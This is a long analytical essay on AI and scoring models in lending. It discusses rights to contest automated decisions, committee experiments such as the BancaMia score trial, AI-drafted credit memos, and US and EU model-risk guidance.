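*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, including loan decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. The proposal is modeled on due process, the legal principle that people should get a fair procedure when the state takes something important from them. Accurate prediction does not remove the need for such a procedure. A loan applicant whose risk score is accurate may still be refused after contesting the decision, but somebody will have considered what the applicant said.

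Language models weaken one premise of this argument, since they can process a written objection and change a decision. But a model might change it because the objection is well phrased, and the model bears no consequences if the new decision is wrong. The driver still needs an identifiable person or body to be accountable for the decision.

The best reply is that an institution can answer the driver without having a human make the original decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right when governments decide: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. People design and use these systems, so he thinks the dispute is about when they should be involved, not whether they are. A lender could answer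 through an appeal. If the driver's objection is sound, the lender could also change the model, which would help people who never complained.

Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. It took one conscientious person to look into the result and discover the mistake. Her case is good evidence for giving people a way to get a result checked, but helping her did not require a human to make every housing decision. Insisting on human decisions can also make outcomes worse. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city returned to human choices and found defective pipes far less often.

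Huq prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. A statistical model is well calibrated if, of every 100 people it gives a 14% risk of default, about 14 default. If that is what Huq means, the right would not help the driver much. The figure could be right for people with three missed payments as a group but much too high for him. He needs a way to add a fact, which calibration does not give him.

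### Mercy and exceptions

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that any general rule will give the wrong result in some case its author did not foresee. Someone should then correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle called this equity, and compared it to the lead rulers used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. On this argument, if a model cannot detect that a case lies outside what its designers had in mind, a person has to be able to set its result aside.

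Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even if computers became able to make them. He distinguished calculation, which computers can do, from judgement, which draws on human values and experience.

The driver's case illustrates the difference between equity and mercy. Suppose the lender gains $300 if he repays and loses $2,700 if he defaults. If his risk of default is really 5%, the lender can expect to make $150 on him. Approving him is then equity, because the cut-off exists to keep out loans that can be expected to lose money, and his is not one of them. If his risk is 14%, the lender can expect to lose $120. Approving him is then mercy, because the lender would be giving up money because he fell ill through no fault of his own. A new loan may not be the kindest form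 of mercy, though, since he would have about a one in seven chance of ending up with another debt he could not pay.

Exceptions also tend to go to people who know how to ask for them. Levesque (2024) calls elites' exemptions from automated treatment "analog privilege." One example is content moderation, where a select few get human review. A driver who writes a good letter, or whose brother-in-law knows the branch manager, is more likely to get an exception than one who assumes the automated decision is final.

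Unaided judgement is inconsistent as well. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If loan officers vary as much in their sympathy for sick borrowers, the driver's chances depend on which officer reviews his file.

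Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deep flaws in human decisions do not mean machines must be an improvement. This comparison leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. They are right that human inconsistency does not prove machines would be better, but a lender still has to address it. It could write down the exceptions it can foresee. For example, it could require staff to disregard payments missed during a documented hospital stay, regardless of how well the borrower writes.

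Such a rule would make the driver's case ordinary. But the next applicant may have missed payments because her former husband hid her letters, and no list will cover every circumstance. Better rules reduce the need for human exceptions but do not eliminate it.

### The same mistake at every lender

The driver can try another lender, but that will not help if every lender makes the same mistake about him. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman develop this worry into an argument. They begin by denying that a single lender wrongs an applicant merely by using an arbitrary model. A lender that turns away good customers loses profits, but applicants have no general right to make it pursue profits more efficiently.

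Exclusion from credit across a whole market is a serious harm, so it needs a justification. When many lenders use the same model, its mistakes exclude the same people everywhere, and an arbitrary mistake cannot justify that exclusion. Creel and Hellman conclude that lending decisions should be less uniform. This supports keeping human decision-makers only if different people would make different mistakes.

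Suppose 1,000 good borrowers each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses one in ten. The lenders make 1,000 wrong refusals in total, whether or not they use the same model. If they do, all ten refuse the same 100 people, who cannot borrow from anyone. If their mistakes are independent, about 650 people get at least one wrong refusal, but the chance that all ten lenders refuse a particular borrower is one in ten billion.

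Replacing one model with a thousand human lenders helps only if they judge independently. Lenders who share a prejudice can all make the same mistakes. In 1930s Atlanta, a family with an address in a "hazardous" neighbourhood could not count on the next loan officer to think differently.

The remedy doesn't have to involve people, either. Creel and Hellman imagine a job with ten well-qualified applicants, where one model overlooks Alice and an equally accurate one overlooks Juan. An employer that picks a model at random for each decision gives both of them a chance and loses little or nothing. Lenders could do the same, but it might help the driver very little. Lenders that train different models on the same data can still make the same mistakes, and every lender that consults his credit file sees the same three missed payments, so he needs at least one lender to have different information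 about him.

### Deciding people's prospects by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Most machine-learned credit scoring fits this definition, but a scorecard with points assigned by experts does not, nor does a model that only imitates loan officers' past decisions.

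Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a system with power over people is legitimate only if it at least delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. They identify seven flaws that undermine those promises and that technical changes cannot easily fix. The 2023 draft concludes that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so a developer must justify a system before anyone uses it. The abstract of the published version (2024) makes the narrower claim that the practice fails on its own terms.

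Most of the seven objections also apply, at least partly, to a loan officer who forecasts whether someone will repay.

| Objection to predictive systems | Does it apply to a loan officer's forecast? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision; for instance, a higher interest rate can make default more likely | Partly. She can also confuse the two, but she may think of offering a smaller loan |
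| The recorded outcome differs from what people really care about | Partly. She can weigh several aims, but may be vague about all of them |
| Past data do not represent new applicants | Yes. She has seen repayment only from people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Yes |
| Error rates differ between groups with different default rates | Yes, if she refuses everyone above a certain risk |
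| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | Only partly. Appeals cost money, but nobody hired her because she was automatic |
| People learn to game the measure | Yes. Applicants can rehearse a story |

Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They write that social outcomes aren't accurately predictable "with or without machine learning", and describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. They still value it because people can deliberate about bias and values while they decide, whereas a fairness formula fixes one answer and applies it to everyone. But a loan officer who hurries through forecasts all day doesn't deliberate much either.

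So their case is mainly against using forecasts to allocate opportunities, whoever makes them. Two of the alternatives they propose do not depend on human judgement of each case. One is a set of simple public categories, such as the age groups and occupations that US authorities used to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines. People could understand, debate and plan around those categories. The other is a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery might give the driver a chance if he met the standard, but nobody would learn about the hospital.

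The objections to predictive scoring are less well documented for credit than for criminal justice. "Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems in detail, including Upstart. It rates the evidence against Upstart as concrete for only one objection, the limits to prediction, and as partial for the other six, though it attributes such ratings partly to companies' secrecy. It also accepts that legitimacy matters less when a private firm is distributing an opportunity and people can go elsewhere, so a loan refusal needs less justification than detention before trial. That concession weakens if most lenders use similar models, because borrowers then have few alternatives.

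### The reviewer who signs the decision

The usual compromise is to let the model recommend and have a person confirm. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this can be worse than openly relying on the model. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies he surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

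Green argues that a nominal reviewer leaves an algorithm's mistakes in place, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch them. The reviewer's presence also reassures the public and gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The companies and the chief were responsible for putting the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

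Green's other main example is a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so courts have no reason to use a score that must not change any.

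AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool analyses hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision, which a human referee signs if they agree. If they don't, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. Those investigations could help the department improve the tool, but they could also discourage referees from disagreeing with it.

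The first step of Green's argument is weaker in lending than in the police and court cases he emphasises, since some lending experiments found that people improved on a score. The second step does not depend on the first, because Green thinks agency leaders and vendors would escape accountability even if reviewers were reliable. That goes too far if reviewers can get a bad model withdrawn, but a reviewer who can only sign or amend one file at a time cannot do so.

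Green argues that governments should improve an algorithm that ignores something essential, or stop using it if they can't. Before adopting an algorithm, they should also have to justify it publicly, with evidence for any human oversight they propose. By the same reasoning, the driver's lender, if it knows that illness causes missed payments, should find a way to record illness rather than rely on a reviewer to guess it from the file.

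### A human in every case, or a real appeal

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a month, 30 of whom missed payments because of a hospital stay. If it paid someone to read every refused file, at ten minutes each, she would spend 167 hours a month and identify none of the 30, because the files do not record hospital stays. Having a person review every case would help the driver only if she contacted him.

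Only the strict version of individual justice requires a human to decide every case, including approvals. But that person would also have to generalise, so meeting the requirement would not achieve individual justice in the strict sense. The modest version requires that loan applicants be able to add facts, which they could do on appeal. Answerability also calls for an appeal, because applicants have nothing to object to until the lender refuses them or offers them bad terms.

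Under the arguments from equity and mercy, applicants need an appeal to someone with the authority to depart from the cut-off, not to a clerk who can only run the model again. The remedy for errors that lenders share is variety among lenders, with or without human decision-makers, though one lender that listens to the driver would be enough to get him a loan. Under the legitimacy argument, the lender must justify predicting people's futures in the first place, and neither an appeal nor a reviewer can provide that justification.

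The best reason to go beyond appeals is that, as Green observes, they burden people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. If six of the 30 appeal, the other 24 get nothing, and the six will probably be the more confident. The lender could instead ask everyone it refuses over missed payments whether illness or some other event explains them, and have a person read the answers. To benefit, borrowers would have to tell a lender about their health, and the lender would need some proof, such as a discharge letter. But timid applicants would get the same question as confident ones, and the reviewer would spend her time on files that contained new information.

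If the discharge letter convinces her that the driver's risk is 5%, she should approve him. If she still thinks it is 14%, approving him would be an act of mercy costing the lender $120, and the lender must have decided beforehand whether she may do that.

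## How a score changes what a credit committee does

A reviewer who cannot make up her mind about the bus driver may take his file to a credit committee. The members can question her evidence and share responsibility for the result, but they can also put the decision off or pass it to someone more senior. A score might help them face a hard case, or they might use it as an excuse not to think about the case.

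In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015), Paravisini and Schoar tested this with credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to very small businesses. Its average loan in October 2010 was just under $1,300.

### The trial at BancaMia

BancaMia's borrowers have no audited accounts, so a loan officer visits them and works out the figures. For a small restaurant, the officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. Nobody else can easily verify the result, so it remains soft information even after the officer types it into a form.

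The officer then takes the application to a committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can refuse the loan or change its size and length, but headquarters sets the interest rate. If the members can't agree, they can send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager, whose basic wage is at least four times the officer's. The members' bonuses depend on the branch's loans, whoever approved them, so they lose little by leaving hard cases to the regional manager.

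A consulting firm had built the bank a model that estimated each applicant's risk of default. It used age, gender, location, years in business and past late payments, along with the officer's ratings of qualities such as how well the applicant knew the business. All of this was already in the file, so the committee could learn from the score only how strongly these facts had predicted default in the past.

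The trial ran for four months in eight urban branches. As a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to assign the application to one of three groups. In the control group, the committee decided without a score. In the second group, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind. Officers had already collected their information by then, so knowing that a score was coming could not affect how carefully they prepared a file.

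The third group allowed Paravisini and Schoar to separate two effects of a score. The information effect is that members may learn something from the number. The incentive effect is that members may work harder or speak more honestly if a colleague's praise for a friend's business is about to appear beside an estimate of the friend's risk. If only information mattered, a committee would make a careless provisional decision and often revise it after seeing the score. If incentives mattered, its behaviour would change before it saw the score, while it still had the same facts as a control committee.

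| | No score | Score first | Provisional decision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Left undecided | 11.0% | 6.9% | 6.1% before the score, 5.0% after |
| Average discussion | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Refusals, as a share of decisions | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjustment for differences between applications, scores cut the share that committees left undecided by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Referrals to regional managers fell by 48%. Requests for more information fell by 27%, though that estimate is less certain. The committees themselves spent about 46 seconds longer on each application, with most of the increase in cases that already took longer than average.

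About 75% of the third group's increase in decisions came before anyone saw the score. After seeing it, committees changed only eight of their 523 provisional decisions. Seven referrals became approvals and one approval became a referral, but none switched between approval and refusal. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew.

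That is the most natural reading, but the third group's committees, unlike the control group's, could also revise their answer a minute later, and people may commit themselves more readily when they can still back out. A fourth group that made a provisional decision and then saw no score would have shown how much this mattered. Control committees also left only 37 applications undecided, so a few cases could change the percentages noticeably.

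The gap between applications with and without scores was 8 percentage points in the first month and disappeared by the third. Paravisini and Schoar think that committees had learned to guess the score from the file. If so, the trial understates the score's effect, because committees were applying the model's criteria even when they had no score. But the committees may simply have got into the habit of reaching a decision.

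### Defaults, profit and the size of loans

The trial gives much stronger evidence that scores saved managers' time than that they improved lending. Default rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. The evidence of better lending comes from a separate comparison of the eight pilot branches with eight similar ones. During the pilot, the default rate in the pilot branches fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, and the bank collected about $1.50 more per $100 lent. If scores had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The researchers chose the pilot branches themselves, which removes one source of bias, but they did not choose them at random.

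The bank made about as many loans as before and lent about as much in total. Committees with scores refused slightly more applicants, but Paravisini and Schoar infer that these applicants would have been turned down anyway, either by a regional manager or at a second meeting.

Refusals were rare throughout. Control committees refused one applicant in 298 decisions, because officers had already screened out weak applicants and advised risky ones to ask for less. The committees mostly decided how much to lend. They changed the requested amount in most approvals (the paper gives both 70% and 92%), and the average difference was about $266. Scores had no detectable effect on the average amount approved.

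The trial therefore shows little about how a score affects applicants who are close to being refused. At BancaMia, an officer could have turned the bus driver away on the first visit, before he reached a committee, and the bank discards its information about people who get no further.

When a committee refers fewer applicants to the regional manager, more decisions stay with people who can ask the officer about the lunchtime tables. The manager has to decide without the officer in the room. But a case that stays in the branch doesn't get a second look from someone more experienced. The trial's control group had only 16 referrals, too few to measure what difference that second look made.

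### Courage or cover

Paravisini and Schoar describe two ways a score could affect committee members who worry about blame. The first is that it could embolden them to act on what they know. A committee that trusts its officer's account of a restaurant may still hesitate to lend, because the members will look foolish if the loan fails and they had only an impression to go on. A good score gives them something to point to if they have to defend the decision.

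The same protection could make them lazy. Suppose the restaurant has a good score but the officer has heard that its cook is leaving. If she mentions this and the committee cuts the loan, the bank may lose a reliable customer on her word. If she says nothing and the restaurant fails, everyone can say the score was good. Paravisini and Schoar call this catering to the score.

They find no sign of catering, since loans at the pilot branches performed better than the scores alone would have predicted. But that finding rests on the same uncertain comparison between branches. The score also included the officers' own ratings, so a committee that relied on it was still using part of what the officer knew. If the score were built only from bank transactions and credit records, catering would discard much more of the officer's knowledge.

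The trial was also too short to test whether a good score would appeal to committees as an excuse for a bad loan. The share of loans in default more than doubled between six and twelve months, so most of the defaults came after the trial had ended. Committees had little chance to find out whether a manager would accept that excuse.

### Groups that follow an AI's advice

Other researchers have tested groups in artificial settings, where they can control how often the AI is wrong. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US states have used. Ninety-three worked alone, and 233 worked in groups of up to three, which had to reach agreement in a chatroom.

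COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool. The groups were no more accurate than the individuals, and they followed its predictions more often, whether right or wrong. This is possibly because members, as seen in their chat logs, used the prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed.

Using a score as a tiebreaker is a particular worry for a credit committee, because disagreement is often the best sign that a case needs more discussion, and a score that settles the argument removes that sign. Some of BancaMia's committees may have reached more decisions this way, but it cannot explain most of the third group's gain, which came before anyone had seen the score.

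The groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. When a group and the AI were both right, the group gave the AI more of the credit than individuals did. Groups whose members had different habits of judgement, measured by how race and the seriousness of the charge had affected their earlier predictions, relied less on the AI but were no more accurate or fair. A lender therefore cannot assume that a more varied committee will use a score better.

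### Showing the advice before or after discussion

If a score anchors a discussion, a lender could hide it until committee members have formed a view. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, tried this with teams of four students solving logic puzzles. The students first answered alone. Some teams then discussed each puzzle and agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it before they talked. The supposed AI was a script that gave the right answer to 13 of the 19 puzzles.

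Teams that talked before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to reject its good advice. They ended with 75% of the puzzles right, compared with 79% for the teams that saw the advice first. This small difference is weak evidence about which order is better, because there were only a few teams, and those that talked first had one minute to consider the advice while the others had two. The trade-off between the two kinds of mistake is more believable, because a group that has just argued its way to an answer has a reason to defend it.

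This makes the BancaMia result harder to interpret. Committees may have kept their provisional decisions because the score agreed with what they knew, as Paravisini and Schoar believe. They may also have been reluctant to back down in front of colleagues. Default rates were almost the same whether committees saw the score first or last, which suggests that any such reluctance did not cost the bank much.

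By contrast, *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), an experiment on product development, reports that online teams made better decisions when a chatbot gave them critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. That chatbot supplied facts the team needed, whereas a score is closer to a recommendation. The two experiments are consistent if groups need facts early, while they can still use them, and can wait longer for a recommendation. A credit committee could follow that order by reading the file and exchanging views before it opens the score.

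### An appointed dissenter

Committees have long used a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever they personally believe. But people argue less persuasively for views they do not hold, and they may fear that colleagues will resent them. That fear does not apply to a language model, which has no standing in the group to lose.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested the idea with 120 groups. Members again predicted reoffending, first alone and then in a group discussion where they also had an AI model's prediction. In some groups, a separate language model posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion. In others, it replied to members throughout. It argued against either the majority's view or the AI model's prediction.

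Of the four versions of the dissenter, only the one that kept replying and argued against the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no dissenter. The gain was small (0.135 standard deviations) and barely significant (*p* = 0.047). With four versions tested, a p-value this close to 0.05 could easily be luck. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used the AI.

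In this experiment, the researchers had trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the group tasks. The successful dissenter helped mainly with the other defendants. The comparable cases in lending are applicants unlike those in the lender's past data, and a committee most needs a reason to doubt the score when it considers these applicants.

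Members who worked with that dissenter gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings in the experiment, although their groups were the most accurate. A lender that judged the tool by whether its staff liked it would probably drop it.

Constant objections can also make people reject good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an experiment with individuals, an AI playing devil's advocate reduced blind acceptance of wrong predictions but increased rejection of correct ones. When the underlying AI was poor, people made fewer of both mistakes with a version that offered analysis without a direct recommendation.

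In a committee where one member is another's boss, an artificial dissenter may affect who feels able to speak more than it affects the decision. A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said after working with one, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." BancaMia's officers serve on committees with their own branch managers, so they might also value having another dissenter. In the study, however, the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior participant doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

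Someone also has to decide what the dissenter may say. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of groups choosing between applicants, instructs the model to identify the group's favourite and make a factual case for a rival, without claiming that some attributes matter more than others. This is a sensible attempt to leave value judgements to people, but it can only partly succeed, because a model that mentions an applicant's savings and omits her long employment still influences what the group weighs.

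### When AI drafts the credit memo

At BancaMia, the score was one more figure in a file that an officer had compiled, and the officer was there to answer questions. For larger business loans, committees often work from a credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances, the main risks, the proposed terms and a recommendation. If AI drafts the memo, the committee receives a finished argument as well as a score.

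Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a commentary for lawyers who advise lenders, claims that AI tools already review financial statements, flag possible breaches of loan terms and help draft memos. It does not count the lenders that use these tools or measure the results. It also gives a believable but hypothetical account of how such a tool's role could grow. A bank buys software to put borrowers' accounts into a standard format. The software begins to flag problems, then to draft passages of the memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings start to follow its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy.

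No bank in the European supervisors' workshops reported using generative AI to score applicants, but a bank could truthfully say so even if its staff used generative AI to write memos.

The draft matters because two memos can recommend different loans to the same firm even when a committee checks every figure and finds no mistake. Suppose a furniture maker asks for $400,000. Its sales fell from $5 million to $4 million when a large customer closed, then recovered to $4.5 million. One memo might report that sales are still 10% below their earlier level, compare the firm with the most profitable in its industry and recommend lending $250,000. Another might report that sales grew 12.5% last year, compare the firm with others of its size and recommend the full amount.

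Loan officers frame cases too, and an officer with a bonus at stake may frame them favorably. But officers differ in how they frame cases, and a colleague can ask one of them why they chose a flattering comparison. If a single tool drafts every memo, it may make the same kind of comparison for every borrower without anyone at the bank having chosen it.

None of these group experiments tested memos, but if groups treat a one-line prediction as a starting point and a tiebreaker, a page of argument that ends in a recommendation may well influence them more. A provisional decision would also offer less protection than it did at BancaMia, because a committee that knows the borrower only through the memo has already absorbed its framing. The lender would have to get an independent view earlier, for example by asking the officer to write down how much she would lend, and her main reason, before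 she opens the draft. The committee could then read her note and the borrower's accounts before the drafted recommendation.

Legal 500 argues that a good memo shows human judgement about which risks matter, and warns that a machine-written one may be "accurate but uninflected, comprehensive but unweighted". But a language model can also write a confident paragraph about which risks matter most, so a memo can sound like judgement when nobody has exercised any. The committee can find out more by questioning the officer. She should be able to explain why the memo compares the furniture maker with those particular firms, and what would change her recommendation. If she cannot, the committee is relying on an argument that nobody in the room can defend, even though her name is on the memo.

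## Rules and controls for committees that rely on models

Large banks employ people to check the tools used to prepare credit memos. A credit committee that cannot defend a memo may assume that these checks have been done, but they may be narrower than the committee thinks.

### Three bodies and the choices between them

The board of directors sets the bank's risk appetite, which is how much loss the bank will accept in pursuit of profit. A model committee approves scoring models after specialists have tested them. The credit committee decides on loans. Even when all three do their jobs well, an important choice may not be assigned to any of them.

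Suppose the board decides that no more than 4% of personal loans may default, and the model committee confirms that the model estimates risk accurately. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have a 2% risk, 300 have a 6% risk and 200 have a 12% risk. With a cut-off of 10%, the bank lends to the first two groups and can expect 28 defaults in 800 loans, or 3.5%. The board's limit would allow up to 50 more loans to applicants with a 12% risk, since 34 expected defaults in 850 loans is 4%.

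The board has not decided who should get those 50 loans, or whether anyone should. The model committee checked only that 12% was the right figure. The credit committee could give the loans to people recovering from an illness, to long-standing customers, or to the applicants with the most persuasive loan officers, and still stay within the limit.

Other choices get overlooked because each body sees only part of them. The model committee may treat the definition of default as a technical detail. The board sees a loss rate that already depends on that definition, and the credit committee sees only a score. If a product team writes a policy rule, such as Earnest's refusal of anyone without a green card, the rule may not reach any of these bodies. Hardship among borrowers who keep up their payments appears in nobody's reports, because it is neither a loss nor a model error.

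### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which is critical review of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Suppose an analyst finds that a model marks down people whose employers pay them late. She lacks independence if she reports to the manager whose bonus depends on launching the model. Even in a separate department, she lacks standing if that manager can ignore her.

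Effective challenge is better suited to finding errors than to reviewing value choices, such as whether someone who pays late but catches up deserves another loan. The agencies accept that model development "is not purely a technical exercise", and they welcome questions from business managers about unexpected results. But those managers have their own stake in the results, and nobody in the process represents applicants.

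The new definition of model risk makes this worse. The agencies now define it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while their 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. If a model wrongly rejects a small group of good borrowers, the bank loses a little interest. Under the new definition, that model may pose little model risk, even if those borrowers cannot get a loan anywhere else.

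The guidance also excludes fixed, rule-based processes whose design or use has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Read literally, this exempts the rules with the least support. A reviewer could argue that a minimum-income rule based on a study of past defaults has a theory behind it, and ask to test it. But if an executive decided on a hunch to reject applicants without green cards, that rule would escape model review. Fair-lending law would still apply to it, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank's ordinary governance to cover whatever the guidance leaves out. The bank would then depend on its compliance staff to catch the rule, and at Earnest the compliance officer never received the required paperwork. A bank can close this gap with little effort by listing its policy rules in the same inventory as its models.

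Banks have a good deal of freedom in how they respond to the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Under a footnote, they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues. The replacement covers models of every kind and has no section on credit scoring or overrides. A bank can still base an override policy on the general advice to compare predictions with outcomes and track exceptions, but it must work out the details itself. The OCC (2026) described the changes in its news release as part of an effort to reduce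 unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk.

The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because both are new and changing fast. They planned to ask separately for information about how banks use them. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must meanwhile sort out many of the problems on their own. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, seemed to share some of that unease in a May speech, saying that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future" (Quartz, 2026).

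### The OCC's framework for AI tools

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, issued with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that, following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.

OCC examiners can sort uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors to consider, including how serious the decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and whether anyone can explain its output. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, AI-assisted underwriting in the second, and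 summarising internal documents for credit memos in the third.

The third tier seems too low for some memos. It is meant for cases where a person approves the output before anyone uses it and the bank can undo mistakes. But a committee that knows a furniture maker only through an AI-written summary may not notice what the summary left out, and the firm may have closed by the time anyone does. The second tier includes "high-weight decision support", which better describes a memo that ends in a recommendation. The tiers are only examples, so an examiner could put such a memo in the second tier.

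The framework also deals well with tools whose role grows without anyone deciding that it should. Crowell & Moring report that examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, a bank has a problem if it approved a tool to put accounts into a standard format and the tool now suggests loan amounts, even sensible ones.

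The OCC also wants human review to be more than "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of this test. A reviewer may need expertise, information, time, and the authority to reject, change or halt what the system does. Large volumes of approvals can undermine the review. A reviewer with forty files and two minutes for each, however conscientious, would lack the time and probably the information.

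This is a good test, but a bank does not have to pass it, because the framework creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Since 2 November, OCC examiners have been able to issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. If a bank's reviewers confirm every refusal in seconds and its loans perform well, an examiner could raise the subject but might have no grounds for a formal finding. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, saying these could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

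Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, criticises the framework itself. It says the OCC has not dealt with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, has ignored the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk (reported in NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

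The first objection is partly right. One of the seven factors is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, so the OCC did consider unexplained refusals. But applicants can't enforce a factor meant for examiners, and must still rely on the existing duty to give reasons. The objection about boards looks overstated, since Greenberg Traurig describe a part of the framework covering who sets the risk appetite, who is accountable and what reaches the board. That part may also explain the third objection, because examiners are supposed to ask who sets the risk appetite for AI but must not require a separate AI risk appetite.

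The OCC says it takes a technology-neutral approach. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) summarises the agency's position as encouraging both safety and innovation, and expecting banks to follow the law whatever technology they use. That is reasonable, because an unfair refusal harms an applicant equally whether a formula or a language model produced it. But the two documents together are not neutral, because the April guidance excludes fixed rules and the November framework concentrates on generative and agentic AI. A policy rule in an ordinary scoring system therefore gets little attention under either.

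### Rules in the EU and the United Kingdom

European rules deal more directly with credit decisions. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which have applied since June 2021, a bank should specify the products, customer groups and loan sizes for which it allows automated decisions. It should also set out who may approve exceptions and what they must record, and it should have procedures for overriding its models and referring difficult cases to more senior staff. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, which gives the guidelines more weight than their American counterpart, although they are not legislation.

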